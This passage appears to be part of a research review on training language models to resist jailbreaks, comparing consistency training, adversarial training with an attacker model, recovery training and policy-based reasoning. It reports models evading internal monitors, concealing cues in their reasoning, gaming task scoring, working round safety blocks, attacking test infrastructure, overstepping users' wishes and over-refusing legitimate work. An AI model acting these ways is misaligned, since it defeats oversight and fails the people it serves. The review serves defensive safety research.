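| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47 / 83 | 9 / 80 | 19 / 82 | 12 / 76 | not run |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58 / 84 | 10 / 81 | 19 / 85 | 8 / 81 | not run |
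| Gemma 3 4B | 70 / 94 | 27 / 89 | 58 / 95 | 22 / 89 | 11 / 83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66 / 95 | 15 / 91 | 48 / 97 | 10 / 81 | 12 / 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 / 94 | 6 / 76 | 38 / 88 | 6 / 74 | 13 / 85 |

BCT blocked far more jailbreaks than ACT on every model. It reduced answers to harmless requests most on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the share answered in one test set fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. On the same model, BCT cut the success rate of attacks in another test set from 67.8% to 2.9%.

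If training only made a model more reluctant, its odds of answering jailbreaks and harmless requests would fall by similar factors. With BCT, Flash's odds of answering a jailbreak fell by a factor of about 23 and its odds of answering a harmless request by about 5, so the training made it better at distinguishing between them. With ACT, both fell by a factor of about two. This comparison is rough because there were only 191 harmless requests. On the two Gemma 3 models, however, ACT blocked some attacks without reducing harmless answers at all.

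The over-refusal is unsurprising, because every example in the training set pairs an elaborate prompt with a refusal. Developers usually also include elaborate prompts that deserve an answer. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that adding them would largely solve the problem. They also chose each model's settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness. Some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but produced a smaller gain in safety.

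Fresh replies had no consistent advantage here. Compared with BCT, training on older replies left Flash more willing to answer harmless requests and both Gemma 3 models less willing. MMLU scores were 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with older replies. A gap of one model generation may be too small to cause the damage that the GPT-3.5 Turbo answers did.

Using ACT and BCT together on Flash gave about the same result as BCT alone (6.6% and 75.7%). The best weight for the ACT loss was very small, so the BCT loss may have outweighed it.

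Some of the test jailbreaks had also appeared in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with its reasoning mode off, and it was also the judge. The researchers agreed with its judgments 91% of the time on harmful compliance and 79% of the time on refusals of harmless requests, in a sample of replies chosen because they were hard to classify. Errors of that size can't explain a drop from 58% to 6%, but they could affect the smaller differences in over-refusal.

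### Keeping the answers fresh during training

BCT's answers are fresh only at the start. As the weights change, the model keeps training on replies that its earlier self wrote. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead have the model answer the wrapped prompt anew at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and scores each token of that answer. Training then reduces

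$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

averaged over the model's own replies. If the model begins to comply with a jailbreak, the frozen copy finds those words very unlikely after the plain request, and the penalty is large. This is the Kullback–Leibler penalty from reinforcement learning with one change: the reference model reads the clean prompt while the model in training reads the wrapped one. Su and colleagues' fix, which gave the reference model a safer version of the prompt, relies on the same idea.

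Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Both methods cut the success rate of fixed jailbreaks from 32% to 38% down to between 0% and 4%. In a harder test, they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attacks succeeded 97% of the time on average without a defence and about 0% to 1% of the time against the new method.

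It is unclear how much better this is than BCT, because the paper gives conflicting figures for BCT. Its results section says the attacker succeeded against BCT on about 12% and 4% of requests for the two Qwen models, and 5% on average across all three models. The abstract gives BCT an average defence rate of 87%, while the introduction says the attacker succeeded on 87% of requests.

The two methods differ more clearly in their side effects. After jailbreak training with BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored in single digits on all three capability tests, while the new method preserved much more of the model's ability. The new method uses more computing power because the model has to write new replies throughout training.

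### Other targets inside the model

Gautam and colleagues looked for better targets within each layer of the network. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Their attention method compares the shares of attention that a token gives to earlier tokens in the two prompts, $A$ and $\tilde A$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

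$$\mathrm{JSD}(A,\tilde A)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\tilde A\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(A+\tilde A)$$

It is zero when the shares are identical. The MLP method compares activations in the middle of the feed-forward part using $1-\cos(h,\tilde h)$, which depends only on their directions.

The attention and MLP methods both worked well on sycophancy. On one test across five models, the attention method cut the influence of a user's wrong suggestion to about 2% of its original level and the MLP method cut it to 19%, compared with 4% for ACT and 78% for BCT.

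Jailbreaks were harder to reduce. On the ClearHarm test, average attack success was 35% before training, 27% with the attention method, 36% with BCT and 37% with the MLP method. The attention method cut attack success from 49% to 24% on Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything before training.

BCT's lack of effect is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Irpan and colleagues had used it to cut ClearHarm success on Gemma 3 27B from 76% to 11%, whereas Gautam and colleagues measured 49% before and 51% after. The two teams used different jailbreaks and training data. Gautam and colleagues also had only 164 suitable requests for this model and trained a small set of added weights instead of the model's own, so BCT evidently needs the right training setup to work.

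With a small amount of ordinary refusal training, BCT reduced the harmful compliance added by cooperative openings from an average of 44 points to zero. This is a direct way to counter shallow alignment. Methods that match activations on the prompt can't do this. The opening comes after the prompt and can't change the activations there, so the loss is zero before training starts.

### Does the training carry over to other problems?

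*Position* (2026) argues for self-consistency as a shared training objective, so that developers would not need separate data and tests for each failure. That case is stronger if training against one problem also helps with others, as it sometimes did in Gautam and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 27B. Training on jailbreaks with BCT cut the effect of users' wrong suggestions by 58%. It also reduced the added compliance from cooperative openings from 52 to 34 points on another test set. Training on sycophancy with the MLP method produced the same drop in added compliance.

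But that BCT run had not reduced jailbreaks, so its other gains probably did not come from learning to ignore jailbreak wrappers. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers may have helped by itself. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that training Gemma 2 2B on its own answers to clean prompts, with no wrapped prompts, achieved two-thirds of BCT's reduction in sycophancy. The same training made sycophancy worse on Llama.

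Another transfer result is unusable as published. After BCT on conversations full of rejection, a ClearHarm score rose from 0.49 to 0.87, but Gautam and colleagues label that score attack success in one table and refusal in another. The change could therefore be either a serious loss of safety or a large gain.

### Twenty rejections in a row

Those conversations come from the study's only long multi-turn test. A user gives Gemma 3 27B a task and then rejects every answer for 20 turns without giving a reason. The model's replies increasingly read as distressed, and a judge scores each from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of last-turn replies that scored at least 5, and the average score over the whole conversation for the maths puzzles.

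| Training | Open-ended tasks, turn 20 | Maths puzzles, turn 20 | Maths puzzles, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 89% | 4.5 |
| Ordinary instructions | 78% | 47% | 3.2 |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| ACT | 90% | 87% | 5.3 |
| Attention | 85% | 91% | 6.1 |
| MLP | 89% | 95% | 5.9 |

BCT eliminated the problem at turn 20, while all three activation-level methods made it worse overall. The only partial exception was ACT on the maths puzzles, where the problem ended slightly below the starting level but was higher on average.

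Gautam and colleagues blame the activation methods' failure on the lack of a suitable clean prompt. The clean prompt contained only the original task, while the wrapped prompt also included the model's last answer and the user's rejection. The methods tried to match a stretch of text, typically about 600 tokens, that included both additions. Most of that text had no counterpart in the clean prompt, so many different activation patterns could satisfy the loss without producing calm replies. BCT doesn't need to align the two prompts because it trains the model to imitate a calm reply.

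The test measures tone rather than refusal, and it covers only one model. Another model had also rewritten some of BCT's target replies to suit the conversation, so the method had more help than in its pure version. Still, gradual escalation resembles repeated rejection in that removing any single piece of text would not undo the effect, so the output version of consistency training looks like the better one to try first for protecting refusals in long conversations.

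### Making a model consistently wrong

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt, including its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven consistency methods on open models fine-tuned to have particular faults. In models that gamed the scoring of their tasks, ACT reduced the gaming by an average of 55 percentage points and BCT by 49. In sycophantic models, sycophancy rose by 19 points with ACT and 10 with BCT, although the BCT increase was not statistically significant.

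The sycophantic models often gave sycophantic replies to the clean prompts too, so many of the training examples were sycophantic. This also explains why Irpan and colleagues found the opposite. They started from ordinary chat models whose answers to clean prompts were mostly good, and for jailbreaks they kept only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly.

That filter is essential for refusals. If a model answers a plain harmful request one time in ten, unfiltered BCT would teach it to do the same under every wrapper. With the filter, every target is a refusal. But someone has to decide which replies are safe, so the method still depends on outside judgement.

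Africa and Mani also found that StrongREJECT scores for harmful compliance rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the runs used methods that don't pair clean and wrapped prompts, and none was meant to train refusals, so we can infer little from this about BCT on filtered jailbreak data. But the increase suggests that a developer who uses consistency training for another purpose could weaken refusals without noticing. Africa and Mani advise fixing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and retesting for safety afterwards.

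### Hiding the influence of a cue

BCT trains the model to reproduce the whole clean reply, which doesn't mention the wrapper. The model may therefore learn to stop mentioning a cue that still affects its answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two open models that reason before answering multiple-choice questions. Among questions where a misleading cue had changed the answer, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. A control trained only on clean prompts showed no such drop.

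This matters for refusals because developers monitor written reasoning for signs that something is steering the model. If a jailbreak still works after BCT, the reasoning may contain less evidence of why.

Imran and colleagues' remedy, *rate matching*, trains only the behaviour of interest. The model gives many replies to each prompt, and a classifier marks each with $T=1$ if it follows the cue and $T=0$ if not. If $p$ is the share that follow it on the wrapped prompt and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the share that give the same answer on a reference prompt, the reward for reply $i$ is

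$$r_i=-(p-p_{\mathrm{ref}})(T_i-p)$$

Suppose the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A reply that follows the cue gets a reward of $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$, and a reply that doesn't follow it gets $0.35\times0.4=0.14$. When the two rates match, every reward is zero. The rest of the reply doesn't affect the reward, so a model can mention the cue without penalty.

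On types of cue not used in training, rate matching reduced sycophancy as much as BCT on Llama-3.1-8B and more than BCT on gpt-oss-20b. It also largely preserved how often the models mentioned the cue. It was less successful on the cue used in training, which gpt-oss-20b mentioned less often afterward. Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it needed 128 replies to each version of each question.

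BCT did poorly on gpt-oss-20b mainly because it made the model follow the only multi-turn cue more often. That cue was a wrong answer planted as the model's own earlier reply. Precedent in a conversation has the same form, so success on single-turn wrappers may not carry over to it. So far, though, Imran and colleagues have tested rate matching only on sycophancy.

### When the context should matter

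Users' hints are sometimes right. Gupta and colleagues trained two small models with BCT, ACT, the attention method and rate matching on the same multiple-choice questions, then tested them with hints naming either the correct answer or a wrong one. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. All four training objectives reach their minimum when the model ignores the hint, and 80% of the hints in training were wrong, so training did little to teach the models to distinguish correct hints from wrong ones.

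Changing BCT's target answers to reflect whether the hint was right didn't solve this. The models kept more of the benefit from correct hints but also followed more wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, with half of the hints right, as an approach that did better.

How well the training worked also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. Varying the hint's position during BCT helped with hints at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the front. Gautam and colleagues saw a similar pattern after BCT on the rejection conversations. The model resisted a harmful persona better when the facts about it came before a question, but much worse when they came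 after.

The same problem applies to refusals, though a user's explanation is a harder case than a multiple-choice hint. A role-play wrapper should not change the answer to a request for dangerous help, but a carer's explanation sometimes should. The model learns from the training pairs which contexts to ignore, so developers have to choose those pairs correctly.

In a long conversation, the clean prompt may be unclear. The final message may make no sense alone, as when the user asks for another version of something written earlier. Removing the earlier turns also removes facts the model needs, such as the height of a vehicle or a plan to poison someone. The rejection test avoided this problem because its user never added any information.

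A clean version of the conversation could keep every user message and replace the model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements, as Li and colleagues did to measure the influence of a model's own words. This would preserve what the user had revealed and remove most of the precedent, but it would fail if the user's later messages depended on the missing replies. Rate matching doesn't require a clean version, because its reference can be the average or lowest rate of harmful compliance across several versions of a conversation. The developer would still have to decide that the right answer is the same in all of them.

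## Training with adversaries, recovery examples and written rules

Consistency training can spread a refusal to new contexts only if the model already refuses the plain request, and only for the kinds of wrapper the developer includes. Developers therefore also train models against attackers that search for new wrappers, on examples of recovering from replies that have begun to go wrong, and on written policies that explain when to refuse.

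### An attacker that keeps learning

In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail. If those inputs come from a fixed collection, the model can learn to resist them but still fail against an attacker who adapts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to avoid this problem with an attacker that trains alongside its targets. The attacker, GPT-Red, is a language model that started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and learned to find attacks on other models. OpenAI used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models.

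Each round of training has five steps:

1. The training program picks a task, a target model (the *defender*) and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft.
3. The attacker submits a final version. If automatic checks find that it breaks the rules of the exercise, it earns nothing.
4. The defender responds to the final version, and graders score the outcome.
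5. Reinforcement learning updates both models, the attacker towards attacks that work and the defender towards replies that resist them.

As the defender learns to resist old attacks, the attacker has to find new ones. In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate dipped and then recovered each time this happened. Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against attackers that did not learn, including one that could try out attacks on the defender before submitting one. The defenders trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

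An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so Wallace and colleagues trained theirs against many defenders with different strengths. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. Variety matters because a defender trained against only one strategy may learn to recognise that strategy instead of the harm.

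The controlled runs used tasks in which a message is meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. They show that the loop works for that problem, but not how well it works for requests for dangerous help.

### How the loop rewards refusals

OpenAI built separate training environments for refusals. The attacker steers a user's conversation towards help that the defender should not give, either in one message or over several turns. A grader then measures how close the defender's output comes to the most harmful answer possible. In simplified notation, the rewards are

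$$R_{\text{attacker}}=v\cdot H(y),\qquad R_{\text{defender}}=-H(y)$$

where $H(y)$ is the grader's score for the output $y$, and $v$ is 1 if the attack passes the checks and 0 if it fails. The defender can lower $H$ by refusing or by giving a safe completion.

An attack must pass two filters to count as valid. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the reply gives the user nothing new. Most of the supposed successes that Nguyen and colleagues checked by hand were of this kind. Without this filter, the attacker could earn rewards for attacks that do no harm.

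The other filter rejects attacks that do not look like a plausible conversation, which keeps the training close to what real users might write. But some attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation work because they look strange, so this filter may give the defender less practice against them.

The defender's reward also has a weakness, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score in these environments. For prompt injection, OpenAI avoids this by also requiring the defender to finish the user's original task. For refusals, the incentive not to refuse everything has to come from other parts of training that reward the model for being useful.

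### Planted instructions and harmful requests

The best-known results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection. In an automated exercise that planted instructions in material an agent reads, Wallace and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often against each new OpenAI model, and less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and about 0.05% for attacks that arrive directly in the conversation.

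These figures don't measure refusals. Wallace and colleagues say they added GPT-Red's prompt-injection attacks to GPT-5.6's training. They acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks.

The refusal results are much less impressive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which attackers probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation, with the product's separate safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors, particularly GPT-5.5. In a test of planted instructions, by contrast, the share of attacks resisted rose from 69.7% for GPT-5.4 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

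OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. Sol produced about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5 did. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. This method covers ordinary use better than an attack test does, but because GPT-5.5 wrote all the earlier replies, it would miss any conversation that Sol's own earlier replies would have made worse.

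It makes sense that robustness to planted instructions and robustness to jailbreaks diverged. A model can resist planted instructions by learning the fairly general rule that text in a web page or an email has no authority to give orders. A jailbreak comes from the user, who does have that authority, so the model has to judge what the user is asking for.

Resistance to instructions planted by third parties also did little to stop models from going too far to complete a user's task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rates remained low.

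### Learning to stop partway through a reply

Adversarial training is meant to prevent a model from starting a harmful reply, while recovery training teaches it to stop one it has already started. According to the shallow-alignment hypothesis, refusal training mostly shapes the first few words of a reply. If so, a model that begins to cooperate will usually continue. Qi and colleagues (2024) countered this by training on examples in which a harmful reply has begun and the correct continuation is a refusal.

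In the earlier illustration of shallow alignment, a context made half of the replies begin cooperatively. If recovery training cut the share of those replies that go on to give harmful help from 90% to 10%, the overall rate of harmful help would fall from 45% to 5%, even though half of the replies would still begin cooperatively.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combined recovery examples with a second objective that makes the harmful reply itself less likely. Their method, DOOR, minimises

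$$\mathcal L_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb E\left[-\log\pi_\theta\big(y^s\mid x\oplus y^h_{<k}\big)-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^h\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y^s$ is a refusal and $y^h$ is a harmful reply. The symbol $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text, and $y^h_{<k}$ is the opening of the harmful reply, cut off at a random point. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for a refusal that follows a harmful opening.

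The second term is easier to read in another form. If $\rho$ is the probability of the harmful reply divided by its probability under the reference model, the term equals

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+\rho^{\beta}\big)$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. Before training, $\rho$ is 1 and the term is about 2.77. It falls to about 0.38 once the harmful reply is a hundred times less likely than before. The term can never fall below zero, so the push against the harmful reply fades as that reply becomes rare. In their experiments, a cruder method that kept driving that reply's probability down badly damaged the model.

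### Why comparing two replies may not be enough

DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, also pushes refusals up and harmful replies down. Zhao and colleagues argue that it stops pushing too early. In their analysis, the strength of its push towards the refusal is proportional to

$$w=\frac{\rho_h^{\beta}}{\rho_s^{\beta}+\rho_h^{\beta}}$$

where $\rho_s$ and $\rho_h$ compare the current probabilities of the refusal and the harmful reply with those under the reference model.

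Suppose the reference model gives a particular refusal 1% of the time and a particular harmful reply 80% of the time. After some training, the figures are 4% and 20%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, $\rho_s^\beta$ is 2 and $\rho_h^\beta$ is 0.5, so $w$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. DPO now pushes less than half as hard as it did at the start, although the model still rarely gives the refusal. The other 76% of the probability now goes to replies outside the training pair, and some of those may be harmful too.

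With DOOR, the corresponding weight on the refusal stays at 1. This analysis covers one token at a time and omits the harmful opening, so it explains the motivation for the method better than it predicts the results.

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the words that turn a reply around, such as "Sorry" or "However". They compared a safety-trained model with the reference model and weighted each token of the refusal by

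$$\beta_t=\left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the safety-trained model and $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. With $\tau=1$, a word that has a probability of 0.8 in the safety-trained model and 0.2 in the reference model gets a weight of 4. A word that is equally likely in both gets a weight of 1.

To preserve usefulness, they mixed the safety loss with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions:

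$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{safety}}+0.8\,\mathcal L_{\text{harmless}}$$

### How far recovery carries over

Zhao and colleagues trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, then supplied harmful openings of 3 to 25 tokens. Attack success stayed low at every length with both versions of DOOR. They report that DOOR also protected against machine-optimised text added to a request and against multi-turn attacks, including some on requests unlike those in training.

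The multi-turn result is the most relevant here because the recovery examples contained only a single request and the start of a reply. What the model learned about turning back from harmful text seems to carry over, at least partly, to conversations. But the test with supplied openings used 25 tokens, about a sentence, so it doesn't cover a long conversation in which the context may contain pages of the model's own concessions.

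Recovery also comes too late if the first sentence already contains the dangerous detail. In *TAF-MED*, models that gave an unsafe second reply returned to a safe one about a fifth of the time, but by then they had already revealed the information. A developer could extend the method to conversations by placing a partly unsafe earlier turn in the context and training the model to refuse at the next one. *HARC* found that the harm signal returns while a model writes a harmful reply, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the model has the information it needs to stop.

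The second half of DOOR suits requests that nobody should get an answer to, but it has a different problem with requests that are only sometimes harmful. The carer and the poisoner could receive the same text about which medicines interact, so training that makes this text less likely for one may make it less likely for the other. The harmless examples in the training data reduce this risk only if they include questions close to the dangerous ones.

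### Reasoning from a written policy

Examples of refusals teach a model to decline certain requests, but the model has to infer why. *Deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a reasoning model to think about a written safety policy before it answers. The GPT-5 recipe described earlier uses this idea and removes the policy text from the prompt in the final training. A model trained this way can handle a case that no example covered if it recalls the right part of the policy and applies it correctly.

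OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow its policies and resist attempts to bypass them. There is good reason to believe this. A model that reasons first can change course before the user sees anything, so its decision no longer depends entirely on the opening words of its answer. Cisco also found that switching on reasoning roughly halved the success of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, which supports the claim.

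The written policy also has to describe a good answer for cases where a flat refusal would be wrong. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI uses in all the GPT-5 models, handles these cases by rewarding the model for helping as much as the policy allows.

The safe-completion reward, helpfulness times safety, rules out a trade when safety is zero, but not when safety is merely a little lower. Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, and a more detailed one scores 0.8 and 0.7. The rewards are

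$$0.9\times0.5=0.45,\qquad 0.8\times0.7=0.56$$

so training favours the less safe reply. In a single exchange, that may be the right choice. In a conversation that escalates gradually, a user could collect many such small concessions, and a reward that scores one reply at a time does not add them up.

Safe completions might also change the precedent that a conversation sets. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, earlier refusals made models much more cautious about the same request. A model that mostly gives partial help leaves fewer refusals in the conversation. But a partial answer that clearly states its limit could have the same effect as a refusal. Researchers could test this by replacing earlier refusals with safe completions and keeping the final request the same.

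Removing the policy from the prompt assumes that the model has learned it thoroughly. Results from another developer, Anthropic, suggest that this is hard. Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than without a system prompt, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Training on Claude's constitution evidently didn't make written rules in the context redundant. This fits the guess that agents in *BLINDSPOT* kept their refusals better because the relevant policy stayed in their context.

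### How reasoning can lead to compliance

A model that reasons at length also has more chances to find a justification. Claude Mythos 5, for example, judged an upload unacceptable, then went ahead because it had decided that the internet was simulated. Reasoning did little to stop Qwen3-14B from complying with role-play requests, and some models in Meincke and colleagues' experiments recognised the persuasion tactic and complied anyway.

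The Qwen result suggests that reasoning is of little use unless the model is also trained on when to refuse. The Mythos case is harder to fix with a better policy, because the model already had a correct rule against attacking real systems but wrongly reasoned that the system was fake.

Attackers can also target a model's reasoning directly. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red learned to write text imitating the defender's reasoning, which the defender treated as a conclusion it had already reached. In a test of this type of attack, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of attempts, whereas GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. These attacks were prompt injections, so the improvement doesn't automatically carry over to refusals. But the result shows how the methods can support each other, because adversarial training found and largely fixed a weakness that reasoning had introduced.

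Written reasoning also lets developers see why a model complied, but this benefit may be shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning contains, and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Even so, developers have less reason than before to be reassured when a model's reasoning mentions the policy and reaches a sensible conclusion.

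### Attacks the model did not train on

The newest models provide the best evidence on whether robustness extends to unfamiliar attacks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested it on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra refused at high rates across these tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

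The comparison with older models probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI explains that the attackers wrote the fixed prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. If the cyber figures come from prompts of this kind, some of the gap is due to how OpenAI chose the prompts.

The multi-turn test is fairer because its attackers adapt to each model. They were also quite different from the attackers in Astra's training. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, whereas GPT-5.6 had shown no such gain. OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it resists every attempt in the attacker's budget. Results at large budgets are therefore the least certain, as OpenAI warned when it reported this test for GPT-5.6.

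OpenAI credits new robustness training for the improvement. But Astra also differs from GPT-5.6 in its pretraining data, its grading during reinforcement learning and its general ability, so the improvement can't be attributed to adversarial training alone. The separate classifiers were switched off, so the result does show that the model's own refusals can improve against unfamiliar multi-turn attackers.

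### When the assigned task is out of reach

Astra also did better when no attacker was involved. OpenAI trained it on many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they came up in training. It then ran these tests at the highest reasoning setting:

| Situation | Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
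| A safety reviewer has blocked an action | Tries to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error stands in the way | Looks for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| A cyber task is extremely hard or impossible | Attacks the test's own infrastructure | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training finished, and did not create training environments aimed at the third. In the third test, Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time, so it almost always ended without a solution instead of taking the forbidden route. Pressure to complete tasks works against this behaviour.

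The 19% shows that the pressure remains, although most of those cases involved low stakes. OpenAI also cautions that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that a rate of zero here does not mean Astra will stay within every boundary elsewhere. The high rates for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort suggest that reasoning alone doesn't remove this problem, so training has to reward stopping.

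### Refusals can disappear in the next model

An improvement in one model may not carry over to its successor. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with the separate biological classifiers switched off, which rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening. Comparable early versions of GPT-6 Astra had not shown this problem.

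After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio says the variants it tested shared an underlying checkpoint and differed in their safeguards, so the fix may not have required retraining the model. The episode is a good reason to retest a model's own refusals at every release with the other defences off, because with them on, nobody would have noticed that the refusals had gone.

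### Long conversations

None of these methods is naturally suited to long conversations, but adversarial training comes closest. Its attacker can find gradual attacks that developers didn't think to include, and the defender can then train on them. GPT-Red has multi-turn environments built for this, but it has spent less time in them than on prompt injection. Recovery training requires someone to decide where the conversation went wrong. A written policy can refer to the whole conversation, but the reward is usually based on only the latest reply.

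Anthropic's recent reports show little change on multi-turn tests. Anthropic found Opus 5 in line with Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about level with Mythos 5, though Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The lack of change may be partly because some of these tests leave little room for improvement. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 almost always handled the election-related conversations well.

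An overall score could hide a change in how early a model raises concerns. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performs comparably to Sonnet 4.6 overall, but tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation. This could matter a good deal because most of the loss of safety in Salmani and Lewis's experiment happened within the first six replies, so a model that waits until the request is openly harmful may already have set a bad precedent.

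OpenAI has also tested Astra in long conversations with simulated users on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three. The score is the share of the model's messages that are safe, which can look reassuring even when many conversations contain a failure. If 98% of messages were safe and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would still have about a one in three chance of containing an unsafe one:

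$$1-0.98^{20}\approx0.33$$

In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure. Reporting the failure rate after a refusal alongside the message score would show by how much.

### The price in ordinary helpfulness

If an attacker makes only harmful requests, the defender learns to refuse whenever a conversation is elaborate. An unbalanced set of examples has a similar effect in consistency training. Recovery training could also teach a model to break off legitimate answers that contain alarming words. Of these methods, only safe-completion training directly rewards helpfulness, so it makes sense to combine it with the other two. GPT-Red's refusal environments already count a safe completion as a successful defence, but they give no extra reward for a useful one.

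OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while being more helpful on legitimate ones, so greater robustness doesn't have to mean more over-refusal. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on the model without its surrounding safeguards.

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, with extra checks sometimes slowing or stopping legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. The model could therefore refuse a security researcher whose account is wrongly flagged but answer the same question from an ordinary user.

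## Telling an honest clarification from manipulation

When a model refuses a security researcher's request, the researcher will usually explain what the work is for, and an attacker posing as a researcher will do the same. If the model never changes its answer after an explanation, it will refuse too many legitimate requests, but if it always does, it will help anyone willing to lie.

### Two people with the same story

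Suppose two people each ask a chat model how to get past the lock on a phone, and it declines. Each replies that the phone belonged to their father, who died last month, and that the family's photographs are on it. One is telling the truth, and the other is lying about a phone they found on a train. Because the two conversations contain the same words, the model's probabilities for its next reply are the same in both, and training cannot make them differ.

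The developer can still decide how much the story should count. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person is honest after sending the message $m$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid m)}{P(\text{dishonest}\mid m)}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})}\times\frac{P(m\mid\text{honest})}{P(m\mid\text{dishonest})}$$

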